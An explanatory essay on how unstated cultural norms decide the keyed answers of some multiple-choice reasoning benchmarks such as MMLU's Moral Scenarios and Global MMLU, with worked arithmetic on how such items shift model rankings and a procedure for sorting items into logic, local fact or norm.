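# Cultural value judgments in multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks: when a question has no single correct answer

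## How a cultural norm can decide the answer to a reasoning question

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers compare them mostly by setting them tests. The usual name for such a test is a benchmark, which the Blog of the APA's *A Category Mistake* (2022) describes as a dataset together with a metric for performance on some task. In a multiple-choice benchmark the dataset is a collection of items, an item being one question together with its answer options. The people who build the benchmark choose one option per item to count as correct. These choices make up the answer key, and another name for a keyed option is the gold label. The metric is usually accuracy:

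accuracy = (items on which the model picks the keyed option) ÷ (all items)

A model that picks the option marked correct on 150 of 200 questions has an accuracy of 75%. With four options per question, random guessing gives about 25%.

One widely used benchmark of this kind is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions, including practice questions for real examinations. In one question, 30 players form teams of 5, and the option marked correct is to divide 30 by 5 to get 6 teams, which is right regardless of a person's upbringing.

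For other items, the answer key is right only if the reader holds a certain norm, meaning a group's shared expectation about how people should behave. A reader from a group with a different norm can reason just as carefully and choose another option, so it is unclear whether the key marks the correct answer or only the one familiar to the people who wrote it.

### The premise that the question leaves out

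*mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for commonsense reasoning, defines deductive reasoning as the step from general premises to specific conclusions, and lists it separately from social reasoning, the understanding of social interactions and norms. An etiquette question usually needs both. Take an invented item:

> Mara is having dinner at a colleague's home. Her host has filled her plate. She has enjoyed the food and is no longer hungry, but a few mouthfuls remain. What should she do?
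>
> (A) Finish the food.
> (B) Leave the last mouthfuls on the plate.
> (C) Ask for a bag to take them home.
> (D) Put them back in the serving dish.

Suppose the key is A. Written out as an argument, the item supplies two premises:

1. Mara is a guest, and her host has served her.
2. A few mouthfuls remain, which she could eat or leave.

Nothing follows from these about what she *should* do. They are compatible with all four options. To reach A, the reader has to add something:

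3. A guest should finish what the host has served, because leftovers suggest that the food was poor.

Now A follows. But strike out premise 3 and put another in its place:

3′. A guest should leave a little, because an empty plate suggests that the host served too little.

Now B follows by the same logical step. If F is the stated facts and N₁ and N₂ are the two norms, then F and N₁ together imply A, F and N₂ together imply B, and F alone implies neither. The gap between facts and any "should" is an old one in philosophy. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) cites David Hume for the distinction between knowledge of what is and knowledge of what should be. The paper introduced ETHICS, a large dataset of everyday moral scenarios.

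Mara's dinner is a value-dependent item, meaning that its answer follows only if the reader assumes a norm or value that the item does not state. It is a poor test of reasoning because both answers rest on the same trivial deduction and differ only in the premise. A model that picks B may have reasoned correctly, and one that picks A may only have repeated a habit common in its training text. This casts doubt on the item's construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

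The missing premise, premise 3, also doesn't specify which guests it covers. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts norms by whom they bind. The rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice belongs to Chinese dining etiquette, where the gesture recalls funeral ritual, while the prohibition of torture binds everyone. The argument for A therefore needs the further assumption that Mara's dinner takes place somewhere premise 3 applies. People do not always agree on a norm's scope. Of 4,345 candidate norms, *ScopeBench* kept the 3,323 for which at least two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label.

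Norms also differ in strictness. *CultureForest* (2026) records the specific norms behind each of its questions. One of these, for business meetings in Afghanistan, is that bargaining is acceptable and common. This norm permits bargaining but does not make "bargain" the only right option. *CultureForest* therefore checks whether it is ever acceptable to break each norm, and requires at least one strict norm behind every question. If premise 3 were loose, so that guests usually clear their plates but nobody minds when they don't, it would no longer favour A over B.

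A value-dependent item is contested when cultures, or people within one culture, choose different options. Some value-dependent items are not contested. For example, a question on whether a jailer may torture a prisoner for amusement also requires a norm, but almost all readers will apply the same one.

### Logic, local fact or norm

Logic and general facts, such as the number of chromosomes human body cells normally hold (46), settle most exam-style items. Other items depend on a fact about a particular place. In one item from MMLU's accounting subject, a taxpayer called Krete pays part of her federal income tax late, and the amount open to a penalty depends on US tax rules. An accountant trained in Lagos might well get it wrong, and it may be a poor test for a model meant for Nigeria. But the item is locally factual rather than ambiguous, because it has a correct answer that anyone can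 look up.

Customs can also be local facts. "What do dinner guests in this region usually do with the last mouthfuls?" has a factual answer for that region, but "What should Mara do?" does not, even though the two questions share nearly all their vocabulary.

A question's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer depends on a value judgment. An MMLU item on clinical knowledge concerns how many attempts a clinician *should* make to insert a cannula, a thin tube placed in a vein, before handing over to a senior colleague. If a hospital's guideline fixes the number, the item is locally factual despite the "should". Without a guideline, the answer depends on how much discomfort a patient ought to bear so that a junior clinician can practise. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three parts of the ETHICS benchmark.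 In the part on duties, 18% of the prompts needed no ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough. The reliable check is to write out the argument and see what kind of premise is missing.

People also confuse what most people approve of with what is right. The World Values Survey and the polling organisation Pew asked people in many countries moral questions about fare dodging, divorce, euthanasia and other matters, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results by country. If 70 of 100 people in a sound sample accept divorce, the answer to "Do most people here accept divorce?" is yes, and someone who thinks divorce is sinful can consistently give that answer. The survey does not settle whether divorce is wrong, because a majority can be mistaken.

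Some benchmark builders deliberately separate what a culture prefers from whether that preference is right. *The Culture Within* (2026) has the grader check whether open-ended answers agree with a country's documented preference, not decide whether that preference is universally true or whether everyone in the country follows it. This gives the grader a definite task, but the score then reflects knowledge of a documented preference, which is narrower than moral judgment. The same is true of *mSCoRe*, where the correct answer is the behaviour on which a culture group highly agrees. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Many "moral reasoning" scores therefore at least partly measure how well models predict opinion.

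### Four ways to lack a single correct answer

A value-dependent item can have exactly one correct answer, but only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail: the item makes clear whose norm applies, the people concerned agree on the norm, the norm singles out one course of action, and that course is among the options.

Mara's item is flawed from the start because it doesn't specify a culture. Readers apply their own norm, usually without noticing, so A and B are each correct for some readers. The language of the question doesn't identify the culture either, since English, Spanish and Arabic each have speakers with quite different table manners.

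Naming a country helps only if people in that country agree. Suppose the item sets the dinner in country X, and the builders use answers from 100 people from X to build or check the key. If 55 say that Mara should finish her food and 45 say that she should leave a little, perhaps split by region or age, then option A is the correct answer to "What do most people in X recommend?" but not obviously to "What should Mara do?", since 45 competent members of the culture disagree with the key.

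The same 55 to 45 split could also occur without any disagreement. Perhaps everyone in X thinks both courses are perfectly polite, and the respondents, forced to choose one, picked whichever came to mind. We cannot distinguish these situations from a single forced choice per person. A question can also have several acceptable answers without any difference between cultures. The instructions for classifying questions in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) include the warning that several defensible sets of values may be open to people in every culture, without the cultures answering differently.

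Finally, none of the options may apply. If people in X eat from a common dish, Mara has no plate to clear. If the custom is to offer the last mouthfuls to the oldest person at the table, the right action is not listed. Respondents will still pick an option if they have to. Liang and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in a task of matching norms to countries by adding a "none of the above" option.

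A question can also lack a single correct answer because it leaves out facts, a separate fault that can look much like a disagreement about norms. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin judged that 17% of the ETHICS prompts on well-being and 8% of those on duties needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. Adding a sentence of description may fix such a prompt, but it will not resolve a disagreement about norms.

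### Moral Scenarios, and what its country-and-year clause does

MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject draws on ETHICS. Each item presents two short first-person scenarios and asks whether each narrator does something clearly morally wrong. *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two scenarios are unrelated. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example in which the first narrator drives very fast on a racetrack and the second does so in the suburbs. The options are the four possible combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", and the answer key gives "Not wrong, Wrong".

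We can analyze this question the same way as Mara's dinner. The unstated facts are that a racetrack has no ordinary traffic and its drivers accept the danger, whereas suburban streets have residents on foot who have not agreed to any risk. The unstated norm is roughly that it is clearly wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent and without good reason. Together, the facts and the norm lead to the keyed option. Someone who also believes that risking one's own life for a thrill is clearly wrong will choose "Wrong, Wrong".

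The full wording of the question rules out that second answer because it specifies "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". This clause sets the country and date, and "ordinary" makes typical people the authority, rather than philosophers or courts. The word "clearly", earlier in the question, means that doubtful acts count as "Not wrong". The question is therefore about what typical Americans in 2020 would plainly condemn, which in principle is a matter of fact about that place and time. Someone who thinks motor racing is immoral can still give the keyed answer in good faith. The sample item in Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU paper lacks the clause, so it is a question about right and wrong that names no culture and states no authority for its key.

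The clause doesn't resolve disagreement among Americans, so the subject relies on how the ETHICS team selected its scenarios. The team avoided dilemmas and divisive topics such as mercy killing, and kept a short scenario only if at least four of five workers gave it the same label. (It recruited workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, a slightly wider group than the clause names.) This removes most open disagreement but works less well when a scenario leaves out facts. Ma and colleagues found some scenarios under-specified, and discuss one in which the narrator reports, "I cut many of the children's hair last week", which either a barber or a prankster could say. In another item, from *mmlu moral scenarios verbal neg prepend*, a dataset derived from the released questions, the narrator talks to their mother on the phone for an entire work shift. The verdict depends on the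 job, why she called, and how one weighs a duty to a parent against a duty to an employer.

Pairing the scenarios makes disagreement more likely. If people elsewhere agree with the American verdict on a single scenario with probability p, and the two scenarios are independent, they agree with both verdicts with probability p². When the ETHICS team had English-speaking workers in India relabel the short scenarios, the majority verdict matched 93.9% of the original labels. At that rate, both verdicts would match in about 88% of pairs (0.939²), so roughly 12% of paired items would have a different key in India. This probably overstates the cultural difference, since the team suspects that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches.

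The paired format itself makes the questions harder. *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 2023 models did far better when judging one scenario at a time, and attributes most of the gap to the combined answer options. According to a reply under the post, the difference disappeared with GPT-4, so the format matters less for stronger models.

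### The same item in Yoruba

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) provides MMLU in 42 languages, including Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in south-western Nigeria and Benin. An item carried over from another language is called a translated item, as opposed to a native item, which speakers of the language write themselves. The paper's annotators marked every Moral Scenarios question in their sample as culturally sensitive.

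If the translator renders the racetrack item faithfully, clause included, the answer key is still correct, because American opinion in 2020 does not depend on the language of the question. But a Yoruba speaker in Ibadan, or a model meant to serve her, now has to understand the Yoruba and then report what ordinary Americans would condemn. Singh and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that moral decisions may be well defined within a given belief system, but that the instruction in Moral Scenarios ties them to the United States. The item is a sound test of reading Yoruba combined with knowledge of American attitudes, but it has poor construct validity as a test of moral reasoning for Yoruba speakers.

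If the translator instead drops the clause, the item names no culture, and a Yoruba reader will sensibly apply the standards of the people around her. She may well agree with the key on the racetrack item, but whether she would agree on the phone call to the narrator's mother is unknown until Yoruba readers are asked. Changing "US" to "Nigeria" and keeping the key is no better, because no Nigerian has confirmed that the key matches Nigerian opinion. Writing the norm itself into the question would solve this problem, but it would also change the test. The facts of a scenario may also change in translation. "Suburbs" suggests quiet residential streets to an American reader, but a Yoruba phrase that means only the edge of a town might not suggest the pedestrians on whom the verdict depends.

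A low score in Yoruba could therefore come from weak Yoruba, from ignorance of American standards, or from applying Yoruba norms where the answer key requires American ones. The score alone does not establish the last explanation. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on moral questions in six languages, not including Yoruba. One of its datasets has labels collected separately from speakers of each language, so no language is scored against a foreign answer key. The models still scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either they understood the Hindi questions less well, or they judged them by norms other than those of the Hindi speakers, and the scores do not show which.

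## What a single answer key does to scores and rankings

Suppose a model gains a point by answering the item about Mara's dinner with "Finish the food", which matches the key. That point has at least three possible explanations, and they support different claims about the model.

### Three readings of the same point

The model may have reasoned from the stated facts and a premise it supplied about what guests owe their hosts. It may instead have used information about what a group believes. It would then have recognised that the item was written by people who expect guests to clear their plates and answered as they would, which does not require sharing their view. Or it may agree with the group, in the limited sense that it recommends finishing the food whenever nobody mentions a culture.

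A model can show reasoning, cultural knowledge or agreement with a culture's norms without the other two. It can know exactly what Americans expect of a dinner guest and still recommend something else by default. It can also repeat the most common American advice without deducing anything. Reasoning, knowledge and agreement all lead to the same option here, so a model's accuracy doesn't show which of them produced its answers.

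The original item combines reasoning, cultural knowledge and the model's own preference in one score. Separate questions would measure each of them. A reasoning question would state the norm that guests should leave a little food and test whether the model switches to B. A knowledge question would ask what most people in a named country would advise. A preference question would leave out the culture and record the model's choice.

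This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats as a matter of degree. The construct is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot measure a construct directly, the way they measure a person's height, so they have to infer it from how scores correlate. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

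If contested items measure reasoning, models that do well on logic and arithmetic should also do well on them, and a model's score on them should depend little on how closely its answers match American opinion. Benchmark builders could check both, but they often don't run checks of this kind. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

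Even statistics designed for the study of culture have this ambiguity. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared ten models with human respondents on "competence", a measure of how closely someone's answers match those a group shares. In some domains, models scored higher than the humans. The paper warns that a higher score only means closer agreement with the majority, not that a model understands a culture better than its members do.

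### Two equally good reasoners, 5.6 points apart

An invented benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 80 are contested. On each contested item, people in culture X choose one option and people in culture Y choose another. The benchmark's builders come from X. Two models each answer 782 of the other 920 items correctly, or 85%. On the contested items, Model 1 picks X's option 72 times and Y's option 8 times. Model 2 picks X's option 16 times and Y's option 64 times.

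| | Right on the other 920 | Matches key X | Score with key X | Matches key Y | Score with key Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 782 | 72 | 85.4% | 8 | 79.0% |
| Model 2 | 782 | 16 | 79.8% | 64 | 84.6% |

Model 1 leads by 5.6 points under the builders' key, but Model 2 leads by the same margin under a key from Y. Each model's answers are the same under both keys, and the two models do equally well on the items that have a settled answer.

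The reversal depends on Model 2's other answers. If they were all options that nobody in either culture defends, Model 2 would deserve its low scores under both keys. It overtakes Model 1 under key Y only if it matches Y on more than 8 of the 80 items.

The general rule is short. Let c be the share of contested items, a the model's accuracy on the rest, and m the rate at which it matches the key on the contested ones. Then

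score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

and the gap between two models is

gap = (1 − c) × (a₁ − a₂) + c × (m₁ − m₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are equal, so the whole gap comes from the second term, 0.08 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.056. The choice of key can move two models apart by at most c, the contested share of the benchmark. If that share is 2%, the limit is 2 points, which matters only when the models are already close.

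When value judgments make up 8% of the items, the distortion can hide a large difference in ability. Model 2 could make 83 mistakes on the 920 ordinary items, compared with Model 1's 138, and still rank lower under key X, scoring 85.3% to Model 1's 85.4%.

Adding more items of the same kind does not help. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points on the gap, so the 5.6-point lead is statistically significant. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 1 point and the gap would stay the same. Model 1 would very probably match key X more often on a new set of items too, but it would be a mistake to call this a lead in reasoning.

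The ranking harms the people who rely on it. A hospital or school in Y that picks the top model gets the one that departs from local expectations on 72 of the 80 contested items. A developer who builds a model for people in Y ranks lower as a result.

### A translated key still belongs to the first culture

The example assumes that somebody has a key from Y. Translating the benchmark does not produce one, because the labels carry over unchanged, as they did for the racetrack item in Yoruba. Farid and colleagues translated ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios about breaking rules, each labelled permissible or not permissible. They caution in their ethics statement that the datasets may still carry culturally specific moral framings, and they warn against treating simplified representations of cultural norms as definitive. They also point out that it is hard to say whether a model's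 verdict in a language is correct without answers from human speakers of that language.

An answer key for a particular culture has to come from people in that culture. A model's answers in the local language are not a substitute. When Farid and colleagues estimated which moral values influenced models' verdicts, some results contradicted what they expected of the populations concerned. For example, sanctity, the concern with purity, counted for more in English than in Hindi or Urdu. The researchers attribute such mismatches to training data and say that the results do not reveal genuine community values.

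### What happened to the rankings of real models

The best-known evidence that cultural content affects rankings comes from Global MMLU. Singh and colleagues had annotators divide 2,850 MMLU questions into 792 culturally sensitive ones, which need cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, and 2,058 culturally agnostic ones. In each of 42 languages, they ranked 14 models on the full set and on each subset, then counted the rank changes and positions moved between the full set and each subset. Averaged over languages, the agnostic set produced 3.4 rank changes and 3.7 positions of movement, while the sensitive set produced 5.7 and 7.3.

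The contrast was sharpest in languages with plenty of training text, where the averages were 6.8 rank changes on sensitive questions and 3.3 on agnostic ones. In languages with little training text they were 3.7 and 3.3. (Weighting the paper's three group averages by the number of languages in each gives about 5.3 changes on the sensitive set rather than 5.7, so these figures are best read as approximate.)

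Several features of the comparison would push the numbers in this direction even if culture made no difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive set is smaller, so the random error in each score is about 1.6 times as large, and models with close scores can swap places by chance. The humanities supply 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics supply 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the agnostic ones. Some of the movement may therefore arise because some models are better at history and others at physics.

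Singh and colleagues controlled for the difference in size by using a smaller version of the benchmark, which has 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions per language. They report that rankings were still more volatile on the sensitive questions. In their table for seven models, however, the rankings in Hindi and Italian changed more on the agnostic questions.

About 55% of the 792 culturally sensitive questions in Global MMLU require only geographic knowledge, so most of the set tests local facts. Moral Scenarios contributes 50 questions, or about 6%. Global MMLU therefore gives direct evidence that rankings depend on how much local fact a benchmark contains, but only indirect evidence about contested norms. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of the field, cites the result as a sign that rankings may shift on culturally sensitive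 questions, which is accurate if "sensitive" is not taken to mean "disputed".

A newer study found much less movement. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, drew equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions from the same annotated pool, 741 of each in most languages, and ranked 29 models on both. They used English and five Nordic and Baltic languages. To compare the rankings they computed Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

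τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ (all pairs)

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs of models changed order as kept it. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that roughly 18 pairs, or 4.5%, changed order.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and a total movement of 7.3 positions corresponds to between four and seven reversed pairs, or 4% to 8%. In both studies, more than nine pairs in ten kept their order. The conflict is partly one of description, since Singh and colleagues call the rankings distorted while Thellmann and colleagues call them highly stable. The choice of models also matters, because the 29 range from under half a billion parameters to 123 billion, and no plausible selection of questions would put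 the smallest above the largest. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' value orientations, similarly found a stable order at the extremes and more swapping among mid-ranked models. It also found that absolute scores shifted with the mix of scenarios even where the order held, so a stable ranking does not prove that the scores are comparable.

Rankings change much more when the questions come from a different source. Thellmann and colleagues compared model rankings on Swedish MMLU with those on a Swedish set of university entrance and professional licensing questions and found a tau of 0.89. Tau was only 0.51 when they compared Swedish MMLU with a benchmark of facts about Swedish people and events, so about a quarter of the model pairs were reversed. That benchmark is also the only one in the study with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the drop. *MSQA* (2026), a set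 of factual questions written natively in several languages, ranked one model eighth that was second on SimpleQA, an existing benchmark of short factual questions. Another model rose from seventh to third. Dividing the questions of an American benchmark into two groups may change rankings little because much the same training text helps models answer both.

These ranking studies all concern facts. None of them scored one set of moral answers against keys from two cultures, as in the example of Model 1 and Model 2. A reversal is arithmetically possible, but how often it happens with real models is unknown.

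### If some moral answers are correct everywhere

One might reply that the key is sometimes right even though people disagree about the question. If people in some society approve of beating a daughter who refuses a marriage, a key that marks the beating as wrong is not unfair to them, and a model that endorses the beating gives a morally wrong answer. On this view, calling such an item "contested" confuses what people accept with what is true.

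This is a serious position in moral philosophy, and nothing about benchmarks refutes it. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that morals might share universal truths. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a position paper otherwise very critical of standard benchmarks, adds that recognising cultural differences in what counts as good does not require accepting every cultural norm.

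Universalism justifies fewer single-answer keys than it first seems to. A universalist can hold that all guests should show the host that they appreciated the meal, and still conclude that Mara should clear her plate in one country and leave a little food in another. The same principle therefore leads to different answers. Much of etiquette works like this, because the meaning of a gesture depends on local convention.

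The universalist can also say that many moral disputes are disputes about facts and would disappear if everyone were well informed. Some would, but *Jury Duty* (2026) offers slight evidence against expecting this in general. American and Chinese raters placed images almost identically on a scale from Chinese to American, so both groups recognised what they were looking at, yet they often evaluated the images differently. Both groups gave clearly high or clearly low ratings to 266 images, and *Jury Duty* classed the remaining 360 as contested. However, ratings of food and fashion are closer to taste than to morality, so this shows only that people can agree on what something is and still disagree about its worth.

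On some items, the principle itself is in dispute. The benchmark builder may well have the right answer, but a majority of annotators is weak evidence for it, because a majority in the other culture would support the opposite answer equally well. To keep such an item, the builder needs an argument for the keyed answer that doesn't depend on who was asked, and should report the item as a test of whether models reach a particular moral conclusion. Dropping every disputed item would be a mistake, because it would remove the questions that are most important for models to get right.

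### If a capable model should know American norms anyway

Another defence is that an American key does no harm. Models train on text from all over the world, much of it American. A strong model should therefore be able to infer from the wording that Americans wrote the test and predict the answers they would give, just as students learn to give the answer the examiner wants.

This defence holds for some items. A model that ignores the country-and-year clause in Moral Scenarios has not answered the question as written and should lose the point. The defence fails for items that name no culture. Suppose somebody asks Model 2 directly what most people in X would say about each of the 80 contested items, and it gets 76 right. That would clearly show that it can report X's norms. It matched the key on only 16 of those items in the benchmark because the questions didn't ask for X's norms, so the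 low score reflects the norms it uses by default rather than an inability to report X's.

Where a benchmark requires world knowledge that it is not meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores, so that models do not lose marks for reasoning when they only lack information. A benchmark builder could then keep American norms in the test and report them separately. It would also remove a bad incentive. As long as unlabelled American answers count towards "reasoning", the easiest way to gain points on contested items is to make a model answer like an American whenever the user has not said where they live.

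### If no fixed answer can capture a culture

Oh and colleagues raise the most radical objection, which is that any fixed reference answer is a problem, however good the key. Accuracy assumes one correct answer and so penalises valid variation. Any single answer also hides disagreement within a country: framing gun control around individual liberty is recognisably American, yet many Americans put public safety first. Oh and colleagues also cite findings that irrelevant changes to a prompt's style can shift a model's multiple-choice opinions as much as instructions to answer from a particular culture. If so, some of the 72 matches in the example might disappear if the prompts were reworded.

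They also argue that much of culture is in how people interact, which multiple-choice options cannot capture. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. One Korean user reported feeling a little offended when ChatGPT suddenly switched to informal speech. A model could answer every multiple-choice question on Korean manners correctly and still make that switch.

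This is a strong case against certifying a model as culturally competent based on multiple-choice scores. It is also a case against replacing the single American key with a separate key for each country, because each national key would still assume that the country has one answer. Scoring rules that accept several answers address part of the objection, but not the part about conduct.

Answer keys are still useful, since logic and local facts settle many items. Oh and colleagues grant that existing benchmarks help compare models' general abilities, and they propose extending them with targeted tests of cultural failures, such as how a model handles a particular culture's communication norms. A benchmark builder who takes this approach still has to find out which existing items have a settled answer.

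## Sorting questions by what decides the answer

A benchmark builder can find most value-dependent items by reading them, before anyone else answers them. For each item, the builder imagines two sensible people who picked different options and considers whether a calculation, a record about a particular place, or only a shared norm would settle their disagreement.

### A procedure for the first reading

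The reader first covers the answer key, because seeing the marked option makes the norm behind it look obvious. They then write one sentence stating the premise needed to get from the item's text to an option. Finally, they go through four questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

1. Is a fact missing that every reader would need before choosing, whatever their values? Label the item unclear.
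2. Would the same calculation, proof or reference book settle it anywhere in the world? Label it logic or general fact.
3. Would a record about a particular place or group settle it, such as a law, a map or a survey of what people there do? Label it local fact.
4. Does the answer still depend on how people should behave, or on which of two good things matters more? Label it norm or value.

The check for missing facts comes first because a gap in the story can be mistaken for a moral disagreement. An item stays labeled "unclear" only until the builder adds the missing fact and sorts it again. The item about Mara's dinner doesn't name a country, but a reader with a view of what guests owe their hosts can answer it immediately, so it goes on to the fourth question and gets the norm label.

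Some items depend on both a local fact and a norm. Suppose an item is about whether a waiter should complain about a small tip. People can look up the usual tip in his city and still disagree about whether he should complain. Such an item gets the norm label because the fact alone doesn't decide the answer.

Two people, preferably ones who grew up in different cultures, should sort each item independently. If their labels differ, comparing the premises they wrote down usually shows whether one of them assumed a norm without noticing. Items they still can't agree on should go to respondents along with the norm items.

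### What the Global MMLU annotators recorded

Singh and colleagues had annotators tag the cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge needed to answer 2,850 MMLU items correctly, with 50 items from each of the 57 subjects. The 200 annotators included paid professionals and community contributors, and three to ten of them read each item. They also chose the relevant culture or region from a list. A tag counted if at least half of an item's annotators applied it, so an even split was enough.

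The 792 culturally sensitive items, those with at least one tag, make up 28% of the sample and are spread very unevenly over the subjects:

| Subject group | Items read | Sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |

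(The running text of the paper gives 30 sensitive items for the last group, but only 23 makes the groups add up to 792.)

Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western and 4% were South Asian, the next largest share. Nearly three quarters of the items with a Western tag required knowledge of the United States. These shares leave out items without a culture tag. By Singh and colleagues' breakdown, about 45% of the 792 sensitive items, or roughly 355, have a culture tag. If 86.5% of these are Western, that makes about 307 items, or 11% of the sample. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures, but 28% is the share of all sensitive items, and more than half of those have only a geography tag.

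The annotators agreed well on most subjects and unanimously on anatomy. They disagreed most on Moral Scenarios, even though all 50 of its items ended up as sensitive. Perhaps people really do differ on whether it takes cultural knowledge to see that speeding through a suburb is wrong. But the disagreement may also be partly an effect of the statistic. Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, one of several coefficients that correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. In general form,

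coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When nearly all the labels are the same, chance agreement is already high, and a few dissenting votes pull the coefficient down sharply. Thellmann and colleagues ran into this when they used an adapted version of the tagging scheme on native items in five languages. Three annotators read each of 100 Danish items, and 277 of their 300 labels were "sensitive". They were unanimous on 84 items and split two to one on the other 16. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so

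observed agreement = (84 + 16 × ⅓) ÷ 100 = 0.893

chance agreement = 0.923² + 0.077² = 0.858

coefficient = (0.893 − 0.858) ÷ (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.25

A coefficient of 0.25 seems very low for annotators who agreed unanimously five times out of six. The low value for Moral Scenarios could therefore mean that the annotators were divided on most items, or that nearly all of them said "sensitive" and a few did not. Benchmark builders should check the raw votes before deciding from a low coefficient that the items are hard to sort.

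### Why a geography question and a moral question got the same label

The Global MMLU tags record what a reader needs to know to answer a question. This makes sense if the concern is that a Hindi or Yoruba version of MMLU mostly tests knowledge of America, but it does not separate facts from norms. The annotator guidelines list the Grand Canyon, monsoons, miles and gallons, and regional laws as geographic knowledge. They list the coloured powder of the Hindu festival Holi, liberal and conservative attitudes, Hume's conception of practical reason, and logical fallacies as cultural knowledge.

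Questions about where the Grand Canyon is, whether an argument is circular and whether a narrator behaved badly would all be labeled "culturally sensitive". The four-question procedure classifies the first as a local fact, the second as logic and the third as dependent on a norm. The benchmark builder needs this distinction because only the question about the narrator may lack a single correct answer.

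Two of the paper's own examples, which have the same overall label, show the same problem. One is about when a certain warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American commercial laws, and a lawyer can look up the answer. The other is about the "most compelling" criticism of a distinction that the legal theorist Karl Llewellyn drew between styles of judicial reasoning. Lawyers who have read Llewellyn could reasonably disagree about that, because they would be judging the strength of arguments.

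The tags also miss value judgments that involve no particular place or custom. None of the 50 clinical knowledge items in the sample was tagged as sensitive. Yet that subject includes the MMLU question about inserting a cannula, which calls for a value judgment unless a hospital guideline sets the number of attempts. An annotator looking for cultures, regions and dialects has no reason to tag such a question.

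The 792 items are therefore only a starting point for finding value-dependent items, though a reasonable one. A benchmark builder could first read the roughly 355 with a culture tag, then the untagged items in subjects where professionals make judgments about people, such as clinical knowledge and business ethics.

### Having a model sort by whether facts or values decide

*Re³Culture* is a dataset of value-laden questions that *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduced in 2026. Its creators wanted exactly the questions that a reasoning benchmark should avoid, so that more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore could answer them. They had far too many candidates to read. One collection of chat logs alone supplied 286,770 conversations. They therefore had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sort the questions into four classes:

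- N: too much context is missing to classify the question.
- A: facts, explicit rules or procedures determine the answer.
- B: the asker has already settled the value judgment, and only wording or execution remains.
- C: values or norms must still determine the central judgment.

Only class C went forward. Class B is a useful addition to the four labels above. For example, someone who wants help writing a polite refusal to a cousin's wedding invitation has already decided not to go. The multiple-choice equivalent is a question that states the norm to apply. It belongs under logic because the answerer only has to deduce the answer from that norm.

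The model's instructions include some boundary rules that human sorters could also use. A question does not belong in class C just because it contains words such as "respect", "fairness" or "loyalty". Bad grammar does not put a question in class N if a reader can still work out what is being asked.

To check the model, the creators compared its labels with human labels on 100 questions that they had not used to develop the instructions. People had put 55 of them in class C. The model put 50 in class C, and 43 of those were correct. Two ratios describe this result:

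precision = correct C labels ÷ all C labels the model gave = 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86

recall = correct C labels ÷ all questions that belong in C = 43 ÷ 55 = 0.78

F1 combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.82

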